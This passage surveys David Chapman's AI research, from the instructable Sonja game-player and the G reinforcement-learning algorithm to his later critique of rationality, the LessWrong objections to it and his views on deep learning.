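For his doctoral thesis, Chapman turned the idea into a program called Sonja. It plays Amazon, a game he wrote in the style of the arcade game Gauntlet. The player guides a warrior through a dungeon full of ghosts and demons. The warrior has an unlimited supply of throwing stars, which kill a monster in three hits. She can use each knife only once, either to kill a monster immediately or to open a locked door. She can also pick up objects such as amulets that grant temporary powers and potions that kill every monster on the screen.

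Like Pengi, Sonja has a simulated visual system and a central system built as a digital circuit. Chapman modelled its vision more closely than Pengi's on psychological experiments, especially those on how people search a scene for an object. Besides markers, the visual system can use lines and rays, and it can colour in regions of the image. In the central system, some parts of the circuit pick out relevant facts about the scene, others propose actions, and an arbitration network chooses between conflicting proposals. Sonja can play a competent beginner's game without help, but a human adviser can be useful when several actions look equally good.

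The adviser presses a key to stop the game, types an instruction and starts the game again. Sonja accepts a few dozen instructions and has no grammar to analyse them with. Each one switches on one or more stored signals, which stay on until Sonja has carried out the instruction, failed or rejected it. "Go in and get the amulet", for instance, switches on three: one to look for an amulet, one to restrict the search to a room, and one to pick the amulet up. Chapman's demonstration of this instruction goes as follows:

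1. There are three amulets on the screen. The nearest is right beside the warrior but outside the room, so it does not fit "go in". Sonja selects the lower of the two inside and heads for the doorway.
2. A ghost is in the way. Sonja kills it with throwing stars, although the adviser said nothing about ghosts.
3. A demon also blocks the doorway, and the adviser types "Use a knife". There is no locked door to open, but throwing a knife at the demon makes sense, so Sonja does that. The instruction about the amulet remains in force.
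4. Inside the room, the warrior turns down towards the lower amulet. The adviser meant the upper one and types "No, the other one!" Sonja switches to the upper amulet and picks it up.

An instruction adds support to a proposal in Sonja's arbitration network but never forces Sonja to act. The added support can decide between equal options or override a weak preference, but it has no effect unless Sonja could have proposed the action itself. Sonja can therefore delay acting on an instruction until the right moment. For example, "Hit it with a knife when it goes light" refers to a pile of bones that produces monsters and that nothing can damage while a shadow lies over it. Sonja can also reject an instruction that refers to something absent or recommends an implausible action.

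The demonstration shows that one program can combine vision, action and simple language, and that it can interpret a vague instruction by looking at the scene. It is weaker evidence about how people give advice. Chapman chose a scene that Sonja could have handled alone and micromanaged it to show the instructions at work. Stopping the game also removed the time pressure that real players speak under. In about an hour of recordings, their remarks averaged about five words. Chapman also had to simplify the dungeon's layout because Sonja could not find its way through the original, and he realised late in the project that the game gave him few chances to study some kinds of reference.

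Jean Carletta of the University of Edinburgh questioned how far the approach could go in a brief review of the book based on Chapman's thesis. Sonja takes "the amulet" to mean whichever amulet it ranks as most relevant, so the adviser has to see the game in much the same way. Advice can therefore redirect Sonja's attention but not suggest anything new. Chapman defended this restriction by arguing that most activity is routine. Carletta replied that most instruction is about learning new ways of looking at a domain, and suspected that even in video games, advice is most useful to beginners who want to learn the right tricks. She found little in the book for researchers on instruction beyond its central argument about representation.

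Her criticism concerns the same gap that Chapman had conceded in Pengi. Sonja discards each instruction once it has dealt with it, and follows the same advice no better the hundredth time than the first. Chapman did try to build a program, WOMBAT, that could learn skills within the limits of his approach, but he reports in an appendix to the thesis that it did not work.

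## From AI research to a critique of rationality, 1990 to the present

With WOMBAT abandoned, Chapman still had no way for a program to acquire skills that nobody had written into it. In 1990 he circulated a research proposal called "Robots That Dance". He later told Nautilus that people mostly learn to dance by dancing with someone better, and that there is no final exam after which the learning stops. The proposal described a light, weak, flexible robot that would gradually learn to control its body by practice, as a child does. Robots were usually designed to be rigid and heavy so that they would fit simple physical models.

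Chapman also worked on learning at Teleos Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, with the AI researcher Leslie Kaelbling. In *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) studied programs that learn from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that led to them. Such a program will never encounter most of the situations it could face, so it has to treat similar situations alike without knowing in advance which similarities matter. Their G algorithm divides situations into groups and splits a group again when the rewards in its parts differ statistically. For example, if throwing a star brings a reward only when a ghost is near, G separates the situations with a ghost nearby from those without one.

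Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with backpropagation, which trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. In one test domain, G reliably found the best way to act, but backpropagation never did, even though they tried many settings. They attributed an earlier success of backpropagation to the simplicity of the task, and considered the method's behaviour unpredictable. Their complaint about unpredictability has held up better than their comparison. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems learn by backpropagation, in networks vastly larger than any they could have tested.

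### Why the research stopped

Chapman has given two explanations for leaving the field. In a 2017 afterword, published on Meaningness, to his 1986 paper with Agre, he describes a movement that flourished around San Francisco in the mid-1980s, when researchers in separate disciplines found they were reaching similar conclusions. It faded about five years later. Chapman blames historical accidents, not intellectual flaws, and says the researchers mostly left for personal reasons.

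He gave Nautilus a more technical reason. He and Agre had to program every skill by hand, which seemed infeasible for anything harder than a video game, and soon after the dancing proposal they realised that they could not yet turn their ideas about learning into working programs. Both explanations can be true, and an idea can be sound before computers are fast enough to implement it. But if they could not take the next step, the research programme was in trouble regardless of its members' personal circumstances.

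In his memoir, Agre writes that he left computing because he had said all he could by writing programs, and that Pengi was not the clear alternative to conventional AI that he and Chapman had hoped for. He looked for the reason in the programs themselves. Pengi is given a view of the whole board from above and has no body that places it anywhere in particular, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment. It can keep track of an object only by following it across the screen. Agre came to think this was much like the way his own running argument system identified blocks by name. He didn't consider either program a failure, but he gave up the idea of starting AI again from scratch.

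Agre also thought that the field's vocabulary made a clean break almost impossible. Colleagues could describe any program as having knowledge and carrying out plans, however its programmer understood it, and then conclude that it was nothing new. He accepted that they were partly right, because his programs did inherit conventional assumptions.

The two men also differ on what became of the work. Agre reported in 1997 that research in a similar style, including Rodney Brooks's work on robots, had become one of AI's established approaches, but that the philosophical programme had disappeared. He suspected that the Pengi paper owed some of its popularity to the American military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots. Chapman claims in a footnote to *Instructed activity*, a chapter of his later book, that his rebuttal of planning was a main cause of the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a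 period of reduced funding and interest. He adds an apology and is probably half joking. The market for commercial expert systems was already collapsing in the late 1980s for other reasons, and planning research was doing well by the time Graphplan appeared in 1995.

### Abstract thought as a set of techniques

The 1986 paper *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* connects the programs with Chapman's later writing. Pengi was meant to explain skilled activity, but people also do algebra and plan journeys. Chapman and Agre proposed that people do this abstract reasoning with the same machinery they use for concrete activities such as washing dishes.

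They pictured the brain as a very large number of simple processors whose connections are hard to change. Such a machine can respond quickly to what is in front of it but is bad at tracking individual objects that look alike and at examining its own workings. On this view, abstract reasoning is a collection of techniques for working around these limits. People learn most of these techniques, including the idea of making a plan, from their culture. The result is a patchwork of special cases that looks like a general reasoning ability because people are good at explaining their actions afterwards.

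The paper's evidence comes from Chapman's own life:

- Bicycle manuals advise anyone taking a freewheel apart to lay the pieces on the ground in order. To an inexperienced mechanic the pieces all look like "weird little widgets", so the row on the floor does the remembering.
- While putting his spices in alphabetical order, Chapman discovered that he had fourteen bottles of galangal. At each visit to an Asian food shop he had remembered that galangal was hard to find and bought another. He could not have discovered this routine by examining his thoughts, because he had never represented it.
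- When he posted copies of his planning report, the glue on an envelope's flap stuck to a report as he slid it in. After that, he put the report in before exposing the glue. A planner would need a precondition such as "the flap is not sticky", but a careful person can fill an envelope with a sticky flap.

Chapman and Agre suggested that people gradually move such techniques into their heads, a process they called internalization. Someone who has laid out enough rows of parts may learn to remember a list. They also sketched a mechanism for imagination, in which one part of the central system gives another part false perceptions while the connection to the muscles is switched off. The second part reacts as if the scene were real, so a person can try out an action without performing it. Even an abstract idea such as a grid might begin with the skill of following lines in plaid cloth.

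No program implemented this proposal. The authors admitted that they did not know how internalization works in general, and reluctantly guessed that it needed brute-force statistics. The anecdotes show that people often plan with the help of objects around them, but not that all abstract thought develops this way.

### Dreyfus's verdict

Hubert Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger had influenced the paper more than anything else, but Dreyfus wrote to Chapman and Agre that practically everything in it was wrong. Chapman found the letter again while packing for a move in 2022. He now thinks its criticism was entirely correct, though he says it took him at least a few years to see why.

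Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, begins his assessment of Pengi by conceding that Agre had understood Heidegger better than he had on one point. Dreyfus had taken Heidegger's "ready-to-hand" to mean a class of things, equipment. Agre had seen that it concerns what something is *for* in the course of an activity, so Pengi responds to "the block I am kicking" rather than to a particular block.

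Dreyfus objected that Pengi turns these roles into fixed categories with fixed responses. For example, when a block is in the right place, a rule makes the penguin kick it. A skilled person's sense of a situation changes with experience, as when someone who has lived in a city for years has learned to see its streets differently from a newcomer. Pengi learns nothing, and its programmers decided beforehand everything that could be relevant. Dreyfus used "the frame problem" to mean the problem of knowing which facts matter in a given situation, which is broader than keeping track of an action's effects. He concluded that Pengi avoids this problem without solving it, and called the approach a dead end.

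Agre and Chapman had already admitted that Pengi could not learn. Pengi chooses what to attend to from moment to moment, but only from a list that its programmers wrote. The G algorithm went a little further by learning from experience which inputs mattered, but someone still had to supply the inputs.

Chapman's later writing keeps the 1986 paper's main claim. In a Meaningness chapter on cognitive science, he calls rationality a cultural practice and argues that people must do calculus with mechanisms that evolved for finding berries. But he no longer proposes a design for those mechanisms. He thinks too little is known about them to help anyone reason better, and relies on observing what people do.

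### From programs to meta-rationality

Chapman sets out his mature position in *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a book for scientists, engineers and other technical professionals. By mid-2020 he had finished two of its five parts, and further chapters have appeared in his newsletter. The title comes from the joke about water in the refrigerator.

The book depends on four terms, which Chapman defines in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*. Rationality means systematic, formal methods of thinking and acting. Reasonableness is thinking and acting sensibly without such methods. Rationalism is any belief system that exaggerates the power of rationality, usually by promising guaranteed correctness. Meta-rationality is informal judgement about when and how to use each kind of method. In *Making meta-rationality available*, Chapman describes a software team that lacked it. The team could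 not choose between several tools because one was fastest, another was most stable and a third had the best support. There was no formula for weighing these advantages, and the team leader eventually picked a tool with a random number generator.

Four ideas from the 1980s reappear in this work, and Chapman acknowledges the debt more clearly for some than for others.

**Intractability.** In *Acting on the truth*, Chapman groups planning with game theory, decision theory and control theory as theories that are supposed to identify the best action for anyone with true beliefs. He objects that the calculation usually grows at least exponentially with the number of actions and outcomes. In his interview with Marick, Chapman himself gave the intractability of planning as one reason for rejecting the rationalist account of action. He also argues more broadly that no formal method can be guaranteed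 to work in the real world, because an endless variety of unforeseen things might affect the result. The TWEAK theorems don't prove this broader argument, because they concern worlds in which every object and action already has an exact description, while the argument is about whether anyone can supply that description.

Pengi represents a bee by its role in the game rather than by a permanent name. Chapman now argues that objects have no exact boundaries independent of what people are doing. In a chapter on whether fruits are tasty, he asks whether the green cap on a supermarket eggplant is part of the eggplant, and where an eggplant ends and its bush begins. He thinks these questions have no hidden right answer. In *Reasonable ontology*, he calls any way of dividing up the world a tool for activities that people care about.

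Chapman told Marick that Pengi does without the "objective" identities that rationalists assume. Readers have to make the step from there to indefinite boundaries themselves, and Pengi gives it little support, because every bee and block in the game has a definite edge and location. The program shows that a player can ignore an object's identity, but the object may still have one. Identity can also matter a great deal, as in Chapman's example in *Reference* of a bank that must connect the name "David Chapman" in its database with the right man and has no perfectly reliable way to do so.

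Chapman developed Agre's studies of everyday routines into an account of reasonableness. In an example from Meaningness, a cook who finds a piece of eggshell in scrambled eggs has no algorithm for removing it, but can see what to try, perhaps a fork, a spoon, a finger or another piece of shell. In *The ethnomethodological flip*, Chapman argues that an account of rationality should start with everyday activities such as making breakfast and work towards formal ones such as chess, because formal methods rely on everyday skill.

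Chapman also cites his and Agre's programs as evidence that know-how need not consist of true beliefs, and says the programs had "unambiguously zero propositional knowledge". "Unambiguously" is too strong, because although Pengi stores no sentences about bees, its circuit implements tactics that its programmers could state in sentences, and Agre had found that colleagues could always describe such a program as knowing things.

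Chapman's later writing on instructions draws most clearly on his AI research, because *Instructed activity* openly restates the Sonja thesis. He adds examples from ordinary life. A furniture leaflet gives instructions for adjusting the "seat tension" with a hex key, but no explanation of what seat tension is or how to tell when it is right. In a recorded conversation, an oven timer goes off while two women are watching television, and one asks the other to "switch that off". The speaker means the television, and has to explain this when the other woman asks where "it" is.

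He then extends the argument to formal rules. Factoring a polynomial also means following instructions, but here the person must ignore circumstances and purposes. Chapman thinks that ignoring them gives rationality much of its power. Someone still has to decide whether the procedure suits the problem, and that decision is not a step in the procedure. Sonja is only an analogy for this, since it could reject an implausible instruction but not judge whether a method was appropriate.

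### Approximate methods

A natural objection to the argument from intractability is that a good action is enough, even if it isn't the best possible one, and programs often find good actions quickly, as FF did in planning competitions. Chapman replies that heuristics usually come with no limit on how wrong they can be. He says they sometimes work well, but there is no analysis of when or how well.

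That is true of many heuristics, but one exception is the blocks-world method of putting blocks on the table first, provided that it leaves alone any block that is already in its final position, along with every block below it. Every other block must move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, so its plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

Chapman's better answer is that any such guarantee covers only the formal problem. If a block is glued to the table, the plan fails even though the proof is correct. He accepts that formal planning works well where people can make the world behave like the model, as aircraft manufacturers do by controlling their parts and shielding their factories from disturbance. His case therefore depends less on the theorems than on how often the world departs from the model, which varies by activity.

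### Do rationalists hold the view he attacks?

Some of the most persistent objections come from LessWrong, an online forum that formed around the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017), a sympathetic introduction to Chapman's ideas, quotes a commenter named Viliam, who found many useful tools in the Sequences, such as Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy, but was much less impressed by meta-rationality. A LessWrong post about Chapman's essay *Doing being rational* reports that many in the community reject the distinction between rational and meta-rational methods. The post's author still objected to the terminology but had begun to understand Chapman's point.

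Yudkowsky has described rationality as "systematized winning". If rationality means whatever works, choosing a method well is part of being rational. Chapman grants this and says that his distinction is a choice of terms, which can't be correct or incorrect. But he says "whatever works" is too vague to build a theory on. He argues that when rationalists do offer a theory, they turn to something narrower that they can prove theorems about, such as probability theory.

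Many LessWrong writers treat probability and decision theory as an ideal that nobody can fully reach, so proving that it is out of reach doesn't refute them. They and Chapman still disagree about whether trying to approximate it is generally good advice. Evidence about how experts choose their methods could help settle that disagreement, but Chapman admits he knows of few, if any, detailed studies of meta-rationality, and that his account of it rests largely on anecdotes and his own experience.

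### Learned systems

Chapman told Nautilus in 2016 that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, was more flexible than the logical AI of the 1980s. But he said it needed enormous amounts of data, whereas people often learn from one example, and it made no use of the body or of other people, both of which he considered critical to human learning. He said it would be fascinating to discover its limits.

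Those limits are now much wider. Sonja accepted a few dozen instructions in a single game. As of late 2026, general-purpose models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and can do hours of software work from a short request, dealing with obstacles that the request did not mention.

Part of this supports Chapman. Nobody wrote these systems' skills as logical rules, and the systems interpret instructions in context, which he had argued was essential. *Acting on the truth* had pointed to game-playing networks in which nobody can find any propositional knowledge. But the models acquired these abilities largely from text, without a body or the kind of apprenticeship he had in mind in 1990. They can also do advanced mathematics without ever having done a physical task such as washing dishes, which counts against treating the 1986 paper as an account of intelligence in general.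 The paper is less affected as an account of people. Chapman and Agre thought that most patterns of abstract thought come from the culture, and a model trained on text learns from a vast written record of that culture.

Chapman's more recent criticism is about safety and reliability. In *Better Without AI* (2023), he argues that neural networks are poorly understood, unreliable and dangerous even if they never become superintelligent, and that people should look for better alternatives. The greater abilities of the 2026 models do not answer this objection, because a system can perform very well on average while nobody can say in advance when it will fail. He and Kaelbling made a similar objection to backpropagation in 1991.
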